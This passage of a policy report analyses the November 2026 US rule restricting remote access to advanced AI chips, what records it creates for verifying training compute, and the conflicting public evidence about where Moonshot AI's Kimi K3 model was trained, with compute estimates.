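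Congress also considered a bill to restrict rentals. The Remote Access Security Act, which BIS lobbied for, would have given the agency express authority over access to controlled chips through cloud services. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026. WilmerHale noted on November 18 that it had not become law, and by then the administration had acted without it.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

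The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. It is an interim final rule, so companies must follow it while the public comments and BIS considers changes. The comment period ends on January 19, 2027.

Under the main provision, a supplier needs a license if it knows its chips are going to a data center that gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million units of aggregate TPP. Restricted companies are those with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The data center can be in any foreign country.

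TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 that is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,832. National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s, 334 B200s or 223 B300s would exceed the threshold. Every cluster with a reported chip count in this field is well above it. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells in Indonesia are at about seven times the threshold if they are B200s, and Tencent's 5,000 B200s in Osaka are at about 15 times.

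A rental of 757 H100s, just under the limit, could supply the training compute of DeepSeek's V3 in about four months at 40% utilization. Filling the opening example's gap of 9,500 H100s with such rentals would take at least 13 data centers. But BIS adds up the computing at "linked" data centers, which share resources and workloads as a unified whole, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a digital link is enough. BIS could therefore count the 13 sites together if a developer spread one training run over them.

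#### Customers and their owners

A Chinese developer can't avoid the rule by renting through a foreign subsidiary, because the rule applies to customers whose ultimate parent is Chinese. It also covers some customers with no Chinese parent. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a license is required if the supplier has reason to know that a data center's customer is training models for a Chinese company or providing models to one.

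To show that it didn't know about a restricted customer, a supplier has to obtain information about a data center's know-your-customer checks. These checks should cover whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of the customers. If the data center can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. A supplier also can't protect itself by not asking, because "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability.

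The duties continue after delivery. Suppose a Malaysian provider imports 1,000 H100s for a Korean customer, and a Shanghai developer takes over the lease a year later. The chips haven't moved, but BIS considers the change of use a transfer that needs a license. The requirement applies to whoever possesses the chips, even if they had no part in importing them. Suppliers that ship without a license have to warn the recipient about this requirement in advance, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains.

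Data centers that already served restricted customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale points out that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition such a license would lift.

#### Exceptions and added countries

Recommendation systems are exempt, so a data center would not need a license to rent ByteDance thousands of chips for ranking videos, provided the chips were used only for that and the supplier reported the arrangement to BIS. The exemption would not apply if ByteDance also used the chips to train its Doubao language models.

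A separate provision requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use. Recipients with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight adds that a similar requirement applies to the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

Oracle could therefore receive chips in Johor under the monthly reporting exception, but it would still need a license to rent more than the threshold amount to Tencent. The rule does not cover data centers in the United States because their chips have not been exported, according to National Law Review. A Chinese developer could in principle rent chips in Texas, though American cloud companies might refuse.

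### The records this creates

| Record | Who produces it | Who gets it | What it could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | Data center | Supplier, and BIS on request | Whether a customer has Chinese owners |
| License application | Supplier or data center | BIS | The proposed site and customers |
| Monthly report | Supplier | BIS | Chips sent to US-owned companies in the five countries |
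| Recommender filing | Supplier | BIS | Computing set aside for recommendations |
| Warning about later changes of use | Supplier | Recipient | That the recipient knew it might need a license |
| Voluntary self-disclosure | A company that may have broken the rules | BIS | Possibly the details of an earlier rental |

The customer checks are the most valuable addition because clusters are often hard to connect to the developers behind them. The monthly reports also name each recipient's ultimate parent and any further end users, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A verifier with both the checks and the reports could trace a chain of companies past a shell company where the trail would otherwise end.

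But none of the law firms mentions a duty to record which model a customer trained. The threshold also measures the computing power a customer can access, not how much it uses. If BIS licensed a rental of 10,000 H100s for a year, the license wouldn't show whether the developer trained on them for 90 days, served users with them or left them idle. A verifier would need the provider's logs to calculate a residual.

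BIS also generally has to keep license applications confidential. It could privately check a developer's explanation against an application, but an international verifier would have no right to see that application. China would be unlikely to accept an unpublished American file as proof that a Chinese company had hidden chips.

### Did BIS have the authority?

BIS calls the rule a "logical extension" of its existing controls, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This argument is somewhat persuasive because the license requirement applies to exporting or transferring chips, which BIS has long regulated, and rental matters as the chips' intended use. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says BIS also cites national security risks from rented compute, including cyberattacks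 and faster weapons development.

BIS's claim over chips that are already abroad is weaker. A Malaysian company that changes customers ships nothing, so requiring a license for the change looks a lot like regulating the service itself. BIS had said this service was outside its rules, and its support for the Remote Access Security Act suggests it thought it needed a new law. WilmerHale concludes that it is unclear whether BIS has the authority to impose every part of the rule.

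The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen BIS issue a rule it hadn't written. WilmerHale takes the wording as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. None of this makes the rule invalid, but BIS has to process the licenses, and its willingness to do so will affect how many records exist.

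### Were earlier rentals already illegal?

BIS also claims that the 2023 rule already covered some rentals. On its reading, a supplier exported chips "for" a Chinese company if that company was the exclusive or primary remote user of the data center's computing, with "primary" defined as using more than 50% of the total. BIS says companies that broke this requirement "should submit a voluntary self disclosure".

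Tencent was reportedly the only user of the Osaka site, so it would easily pass the 50% mark. If a supplier knew this when it exported the chips, it may have needed a license under BIS's interpretation. A Chinese company that rented a tenth of a large data center would not meet the test.

The law firm Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier deployments "contestable", and National Law Review ridicules the idea that a prohibition had existed since 2023 without the industry noticing. Many people outside the industry had not noticed one either. *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026) quotes the technology policy analyst Paul Triolo as saying that Southeast Asian companies could legally buy Nvidia chips and rent them to Chinese companies.

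BIS's position is hard to reconcile with its old guidance on cloud services, but a court might accept it because the words "for an entity" are broad. Until a court rules, a company can't be sure that it's safe to show anyone an invoice from 2025. The invoice is still evidence that a rental took place, but the provider now has a reason to keep it private.

### Who else could get the information?

Host governments have the most direct access. Malaysia can require a data center in Johor to let it inspect the center's records, and it may soon collect some of the information a verifier needs. In November 2026 its trade minister said data centers would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

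Import disclosures would help find diverted chips. If BIS had licensed 10,000 chips for Malaysian data centers and the data centers disclosed importing only 8,000, the two governments would know to look for the other 2,000. But the minister's reported plan doesn't mention customers, so Malaysia might learn from the power figures that a cluster was busy without learning who was using it. The import figures could also omit chips installed before the plan takes effect.

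Malaysia has reasons both to collect this information and to limit what it publishes. Under the US rule, countries that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions, tougher chip licensing and other penalties, so Malaysia benefits from showing that it knows what its data centers do. It also earns money from those data centers, and their customers may prefer a country that asks them for less information.

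#### Cloud providers and chip makers

In January 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would have produced better evidence about training. US cloud companies would have had to verify their foreign customers' identities and make their foreign resellers do the same. The US companies would also have had to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks, including the estimated number of operations. That is close to the information a verifier needs to explain a mismatch.

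The AI part of the proposal rested partly on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule. The proposal's prospects are now unclear. Even if BIS revived it, a Malaysian neocloud that owned its chips and didn't resell an American company's service would probably not have to report.

Nvidia can ask for information as a condition of sale. To follow Nvidia's reported 49% limit on Chinese customers, a provider must know which customers are Chinese and how much each one rents. Its compliance files could therefore help a verifier. It isn't known whether Nvidia inspects these files.

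The 49% limit is just below the 50% test that BIS now says applied from 2023, though Nvidia may have had other reasons for choosing it. A site could meet this limit and still exceed the new threshold. With 10,000 H100s, it could rent 4,900 to Chinese companies, more than six times as many as the rule permits without a license.

#### Intelligence agencies and China

The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires cloud providers under US jurisdiction to produce data they control in response to a valid warrant, even when the data is stored abroad. US investigators could use such a warrant to get records from Oracle's site in Johor, but probably not from a Malaysian provider with no American business. To get that provider's records, they would need Malaysia's help, or an intelligence agency would have to obtain them secretly.

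Secretly obtained records may be as accurate as any others, but their use is limited because showing a stolen job log to the developer could reveal who copied it. An agency could instead tell inspectors which building to visit, where they could collect evidence that everyone is allowed to see.

China's government can demand a developer's logs, accounts and checkpoints, including records that no foreign body could obtain without its help. It may therefore already know whether rented compute explains a mismatch, even when outsiders can't tell. Convincing anyone else would be harder, since China is the country under suspicion.

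China's Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies to get official approval before they give data stored in China to a foreign court or law-enforcement agency. An international verifier might not count as either, but few developers would share data with one without asking the Chinese government first. A developer's refusal to hand over job logs is therefore weak evidence that it has hidden chips.

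### Does restricting rentals make verification harder?

Rental invoices can now be evidence of an export violation, so an honest renter may say nothing. A developer with a hidden cluster may also say nothing, and the verifier can't tell them apart.

Fear of penalties could make a failure to produce rental invoices much less informative, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the odds are 3 to 1 that a developer rented chips rather than used undeclared ones at home, and that a developer with undeclared chips never produces rental invoices. If 90% of developers that rented would produce invoices, a failure to produce them lowers the probability of rental from 75% to 23%. If fear of penalties reduces that share to 30%, the probability falls only to 68%.

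The penalties also work against the verifier, because they most threaten the data center, whose logs the verifier most needs. A developer that only rents chips doesn't possess them, so the license requirement falls mainly on the supplier and the data center. The developer could still lose its access or be added to the Entity List, the US trade blacklist.

The loss may be smaller than this suggests. Alibaba and ByteDance declined to comment on their rentals in 2025, when the industry thought they were legal. Tencent didn't publicly confirm its use of the Osaka cluster either. Chinese developers had commercial and political reasons for secrecy before the rule, so the verifier can't assume that 90% of them would have shared their records.

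The rule's supporters can also reply that licensing creates records where the law previously required few or none. Before November 2026, a Malaysian provider could rent chips to a Singapore shell company without learning who owned it. Now the provider must learn who the owner is if it wants to buy more American chips. A developer with a licensed rental could point to records made before the dispute began, which are more convincing than invoices produced afterwards.

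This reply is strongest for rentals that BIS approves. BIS reviews applications case by case, and if it approves very few, most large rentals will either stop or continue in secret. A provider that drops its Chinese customers can truthfully tell its supplier that it has none, so the supplier learns nothing about a model the provider helped train last year. Moonshot's withdrawal from its Indonesian contract was an early sign that some rentals will end.

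If most of these rentals end, later mismatches could become easier to interpret. Legal rentals would be scarce and well documented, so a large residual for a model trained in 2028 would be less likely to have an innocent explanation. For models trained before the rule, no similar benefit offsets the lost openness.

The 90-day deadline could have produced a useful inventory of existing rentals, because every provider above the threshold has to apply for a license or stop. But a provider whose main customer is Chinese would have to describe in its application an arrangement that BIS says may have been illegal since 2023, so its lawyers might advise it to end the lease quietly instead. BIS could collect more records if it promised not to penalize providers for earlier rentals disclosed in an application.

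The argument that the rule weakens verification is therefore convincing for past rentals and unlicensed new ones, but the rule should make licensed rentals easier to verify. Which effect is larger will depend mostly on how many licenses BIS grants and whether it pursues old cases.

### What an agreement would need

Neither the United States nor China can authorize inspections in Johor, so Malaysia would have to join any agreement between them or sign a separate one that lets the verifier enter data centers and requires providers to answer its questions. Malaysia would want something in return, perhaps easier access to chips. It could also ask that chips rented to a Chinese developer not count against Malaysia's limit.

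Some hosts will refuse inspections. For future training runs, the agreement could give a developer credit for a rental only if the host had agreed to inspections, which would give developers a reason to choose cooperative countries. Applying this rule to past rentals would be unfair, because a developer that rented in 2025 couldn't have known it would need an inspector's approval.

Access also has to come before providers delete their detailed telemetry. The agreement could require providers to keep the logs of every large rental for a fixed period, and to keep them longer when someone disputes a model trained on the rented compute.

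#### Protecting trade secrets

The developer, the provider and the provider's other tenants would all have secrets in the same logs. The Chemical Weapons Convention handles a similar problem with a procedure called managed access. During some inspections, staff at a plant can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers while inspectors look for evidence of weapons.

A chemical plant can log off its computers during an inspection because inspectors can still take samples and look at pipes. In a data center, the evidence is on the computers, so logging them off would end the inspection. The verifier would instead have to examine the records on site and leave with only a few results, such as the chip-days spent on training and whether the checkpoints match the released model. China would have to approve the release of these results in advance.

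#### Protecting disclosed rentals

The United States would have to promise not to punish companies for what they reveal to the verifier. There are several ways to do this:

- BIS could license a disclosed rental retroactively, which would give the companies the most certainty.
- It could agree not to use the disclosure in an enforcement case, while remaining free to act on evidence it finds independently.
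- It could offer an amnesty for rentals before November 19, 2026 and enforce the rule normally after that.

The amnesty is the easiest to defend, since it covers the period when the law was in dispute. Critics could still object that it rewards companies for taking a legal risk that more cautious competitors avoided. A permanent promise would be harder to accept, because a developer could ignore the license requirement and disclose the rental only if someone noticed the mismatch.

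Any promise of leniency from BIS has to cover the provider and the chip supplier as well as the developer. The Justice Department, which prosecutes export crimes, would also have to honor it. Even if BIS has promised leniency, a data center manager in Johor won't hand over logs that a federal prosecutor can still use.

The protection should not extend to smuggling. Otherwise, a company might disclose a rental of 10,000 H100s in Malaysia to gain protection for chips it had since shipped to Shanghai. The verifier could grant protection only if an inspection finds the chips still at the site or records show where they legally went.

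## Where was Kimi K3 trained?

The public evidence doesn't settle where Kimi K3 was trained. Since Moonshot AI released the model in July 2026, people have alleged that the company used rented chips in Thailand and that it got restricted chips from Chinese cloud companies. Both allegations could be true. K3 also may not have needed any of those chips, because one reported cluster could have been enough to train it.

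### The order of events

Reports disagree about K3's release date, probably because Moonshot released the model in two steps. Moonshot opened it to users on July 16, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). It promised to publish the weights by July 27 in the launch post on its product site (Kimi, 2026).

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot on July 22. His dated post on X is reproduced in *รู้จัก Moonshot AI สตาร์ทอัปที่จีนถูกสหรัฐฯ กล่าวหา แอบใช้ไทยเป็นฐานฝึก AI ขโมยเทคโนโลยี* (2026), an article on the Thai news site MGR Online. On July 25, the Hugging Face page where Moonshot planned to publish the weights, *Upcoming release* (2026), still showed a countdown. Moonshot published its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), on July 27.

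Kratsios made his accusation six days after the launch but five days before outsiders could download the weights, so he can't have based it on a public analysis of them like the one Will DePue did for DeepSeek's V4. Kratsios wrote that "we have information" but didn't describe it.

### What Kratsios alleged

Kratsios wrote that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and had "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models", according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026).

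"Acquired" suggests that Moonshot bought servers, but Kratsios didn't say where they were. They could have been the ones in Thailand or others in China. "Accessed" fits a rental better. The difference matters legally because buying these servers required a US license, while most of the industry thought renting them abroad didn't.

He was also less definite about K3 than many headlines were. He named K3 when accusing Moonshot of distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, in this case those of Anthropic's Fable. His sentence about Thailand refers to Moonshot's "AI models" in general and includes the word "likely". World Journal's *白宮指控「月之暗面」Kimi K3 違規使用Nvidia晶片* opens with the accusation that Moonshot trained its models in Thailand and quotes the "likely" only further down.

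The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations baseless and said China protects intellectual property, MGR Online reports. China's foreign ministry told the Americans on July 23 to accept reality and stop smearing Chinese achievements, according to MGR Online's *ที่ปรึกษาทรัมป์” โวยปัญญาประดิษฐ์จีน Moonshot ขโมยเทคโนโลยี AI ล่าสุดของสหรัฐฯ อ้างแอบเอามาทดสอบลับใน “ไทย*. As MGR Online reports them, both statements are general denials that don't identify the chips Moonshot used.

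Nvidia's chief executive also disagreed with the accusation, according to *White House* (Stan, 2026), though Nvidia and Moonshot didn't respond to requests for comment. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said on July 22 that the government was considering blacklisting Moonshot, which gave the company good reason to stay quiet whether or not Kratsios was right.

### What the press reported

A week after the accusation, The Information reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Moonshot had trained K3 on Nvidia chips that included Blackwells (summarized in Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips*). According to the report, no single supplier had enough of these chips, so Moonshot combined capacity from at least two Chinese cloud providers, and its engineers improved the networking between separate data centers.

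"Chinese" here describes the cloud companies, not where the training took place. Alibaba, for one, has reportedly trained its own models in Southeast Asia. The networking detail is weak evidence that the data centers were fairly close together, since distance makes it harder to split one training run between two sites, but they could have been in either China or Southeast Asia.

Bloomberg instead reported that Moonshot had an agreement with Alibaba, one of its main investors, for about 20,000 Nvidia chips to train and run the Kimi models, according to Asianet Newsable's *BABA Stock At Near Two-Month Highs*. Bloomberg's sources said the chips were H200s, the most capable of the Hopper generation. Alibaba called the alleged supply of H200s "completely groundless", but it neither denied providing 20,000 Nvidia chips nor identified them.

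The denial could be true, but it is narrow, and Alibaba had a motive for it. No licensed H200s had shipped to China by April 2026, so if 20,000 were training K3 there that spring, somebody had probably smuggled them.

The same Bloomberg report cited a person familiar with Moonshot's procurement who confirmed that the company was getting access to Blackwells through Southeast Asia. It was unclear whether Moonshot rented the chips or bought them without permission. The person's account partly supports Kratsios's, but as published it doesn't mention Thailand or K3.

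Bloomberg then found documents that do give a Chinese location. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes an August agreement for Moonshot to rent 32 B300 servers in Qingyang, in western China, for 432 million yuan ($64.8 million). The servers' owner, Lingmeixin, calls itself a distributor of DJI drones. It bought the servers from a company that mainly sells liquor, and pledged them and the Moonshot contract to a Beijing bank as security for a loan.

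Moonshot disputes the documents, saying it has no business relationship with the owner and didn't take part in or approve the financing. Nvidia and Super Micro, which made the servers, say they don't do business with the companies involved. After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot. Someone may have corrected an error or removed accurate but embarrassing information.

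These servers can't have trained K3, because the contract dates from August and K3 was already in use in July. They would also have been too few. At eight chips per server, they would hold 256 Blackwells, which could supply about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, a small part of what K3 probably needed. But if the documents are accurate, Moonshot was willing to rent restricted chips inside China, which makes it somewhat more believable that it had done so before.

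| Account | Place | Owner or supplier | Chips | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kratsios, servers acquired | Not given | Moonshot, if it bought them | GB300 | Number, place and use |
| Kratsios, servers accessed | Thailand | Not given | GB300 | Number, and whether they trained K3 |
| The Information | Separate data centers | At least two Chinese cloud providers | Nvidia chips including Blackwells | Number and country |
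| Bloomberg, Alibaba agreement | Not given | Alibaba | About 20,000 Hoppers | Exact chip, country, and share used for training |
| Bloomberg, procurement source | Southeast Asia | Not given | Blackwell | Number, and whether rented or bought |
| Bloomberg, financing documents | Qingyang, China | Lingmeixin | B300 | Whether the contract is genuine; too late for K3 |

### What Moonshot has published

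Moonshot does not disclose K3's training site, training chips or token count in its launch post. It mentions Nvidia's H200 and L20 only in describing tests of K3's programming skills. In one test, K3 and rival models had to speed up code on an H200 and on a chip from another vendor. Moonshot therefore had some access to H200s, perhaps just one.

The post contains two weaker clues. Moonshot stored K3's weights in a 4-bit format called MXFP4 and prepared the model for it from the fine-tuning stage onward. The format hints at Blackwells, but it doesn't show which chips trained the model, and Moonshot says it chose MXFP4 for broad hardware compatibility. Moonshot also recommends running K3 on systems of at least 64 connected accelerators. A 72-chip GB300 rack would qualify, but so would large systems with Chinese chips, and the recommendation is about serving the model rather than training it.

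Moonshot has also published some of the software it used. According to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, codepointer's analysis of the technical report, the code for K3's new attention method uses an Nvidia programming library. That fits every account in the table, since all of them involve Nvidia chips.

### Can all the accounts be true?

These accounts are mostly compatible. A Chinese cloud company could have rented GB300s in Thailand to Moonshot, which would fit The Information's report, the claim about Southeast Asia and one of Kratsios's two claims. All three sources might then have been describing the same cluster. Moonshot could also have used Alibaba's Hoppers, perhaps for experiments or for serving users.

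The one direct contradiction is between Bloomberg's sources and Alibaba over the H200s. Both could be partly right if the cluster had 20,000 Hoppers of another kind, perhaps H800s or H20s, both of which Nvidia once sold legally in China. The Information reported that Moonshot relies heavily on H20s to run K3 for users, so Alibaba's chips may have been used mainly for that, and Blackwells for training.

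However, some evidence suggests that Moonshot also used the cluster for training. Bloomberg's sources said that Alibaba staff were disappointed when Kimi outperformed their own Qwen models, because the two teams had comparable training resources. They probably would not have made that comparison if Moonshot had used the cluster only to answer users' questions.

### How much compute did K3 need?

Moonshot reports that K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token. codepointer gives a more precise active count of 104.2 billion. Multiplying the active count by six gives about 6.25 × 10¹¹ FLOP per training token.

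There doesn't seem to be an independent estimate of K3's training compute, so the calculation needs a range of token counts. The low end is 15.5 trillion, which the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports for Moonshot's previous generation. The middle is 36 trillion, which Alibaba reported for Qwen3. The high end, 60 trillion, is a guess meant to be generous.

Suppose Moonshot had all 20,000 reported chips and ran them at 40% utilization. An H200 or H800 has the same peak speed as an H100, while an H20 is about 6.7 times slower.

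| Training tokens | Compute needed (FLOP) | Days on 20,000 H100-class chips | Days on 20,000 H20s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 14 | 95 |
| 36 trillion | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | 33 | 221 |
| 60 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 55 | 368 |

In 90 days, 20,000 H100-class chips could supply about 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the high estimate. The same number of H20s could supply only 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 41% of the middle estimate and about 5% below the low one. The 5% gap is too small to be meaningful.

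These estimates leave out reinforcement learning, which Moonshot used heavily to train K3. *Kimi K3*, Diogenes / Oratis's outside notes on the technical report, says Moonshot trained nine specialist versions of the model with reinforcement learning before combining them. The model practiced tasks in 51 million sandboxes, or isolated virtual machines, according to codepointer.

The number of sandboxes alone isn't enough to calculate the compute, but assumed token counts show how large it might be. At ten operations per active parameter per token, 51 million attempts of 100,000 tokens each would take about 0.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 500,000 tokens each, they would take 2.7 × 10²⁵, more than the middle estimate for the initial training. The two together come to 4.9 × 10²⁵, which 20,000 H100-class chips could still supply in 90 days. The total would slightly exceed that supply only if the initial training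 took more than the middle estimate and the high token count were also right.

Distillation would hardly change the calculation. MGR Online reports that Anthropic detected more than 3.4 million requests from fake accounts linked to senior Moonshot staff. If each produced 10,000 tokens, the total would be 34 billion, about a thousandth of the middle token count. K3 could learn a great deal from such text, but Moonshot would still have had to do nearly all the initial training. MGR Online also cites analysts who doubt that distillation alone could explain K3, because Fable had only recently become available.

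A comparison based on benchmark scores could mislead in the other direction. Moonshot claims in the abstract of its report that K3 uses compute about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2. If that's right, an estimate of K3's compute based on its scores and K2's efficiency would be about 2.5 times too high.

### Is there a mismatch?

There is no mismatch for China as a whole. The middle estimate of K3's training compute is equivalent to about 7,300 H100s running for 90 days, and China had legally imported or made roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. K3 is therefore no reason to think China has more chips than the public estimates suggest.

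Whether there is a mismatch for Moonshot depends on Alibaba's chips. If they were H100-class and mostly available for training, there is no mismatch, even without any Blackwells. Half of them could have supplied 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, enough for the middle estimate with some left over for reinforcement learning.

If they were H20s, the middle estimate leaves about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP unaccounted for. About 1,700 Blackwells, or 24 full GB300 racks, could do that much computation in 90 days. A longer run or higher utilization could also account for the difference. Higher utilization is plausible on H20s because their memory is fast compared with their arithmetic. If Moonshot kept the H20s for serving users, it would have needed about 2,900 Blackwells to do the initial training in 90 days. Tencent reportedly has more than that in Osaka, so Moonshot could plausibly have rented them or bought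 them from smugglers.

The size of K3 is evidence for the Blackwell allegations only if Alibaba's chips were slow or busy with other work. The allegations are no less likely to be true, though, because a developer that could train on Hoppers might still prefer Blackwells, which are faster.

### Which records would decide it?

The best place to start would be Alibaba's hardware register, which should give the type and location of the 20,000 chips. The assignment log would show when Moonshot had them. If the register listed H800s in China that Alibaba had bought before the ban, K3 could have been trained legally and entirely within China. If it listed H200s in Malaysia, the explanation would be that the chips were rented abroad.

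Moonshot holds the job logs and checkpoints that would show which clusters it used for K3. The operator of the Thai data center should know who its customer was and when the GB300s were in use, and Thai customs may have a record of the servers' arrival. A verifier would need to know which data center Kratsios meant before using either source. The US government presumably knows, but it hasn't named the data center publicly.

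K3's weights are published, so anyone could use DePue's method to check them for traces of the chips used in training. Traces of Hopper chips would support the Alibaba account for at least the start of training. Traces of Blackwell chips would support The Information's account but would not show which country K3 was trained in.

### The Commerce Department's review

In August 2026 the Commerce Department was reviewing how Chinese companies get remote access to Nvidia chips abroad. It doesn't appear to have published any findings since, about Moonshot or anyone else. On November 10, Stan still described the review as under way.

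The rule on remote access followed nine days later, but it doesn't establish where any particular model was trained. It's unclear how much the review contributed to the rule, since BIS credits other parts of the government with writing it. If the review identified Moonshot's supplier in Thailand, publishing the supplier's name and the number of chips would let outsiders check at least part of Kratsios's claim.
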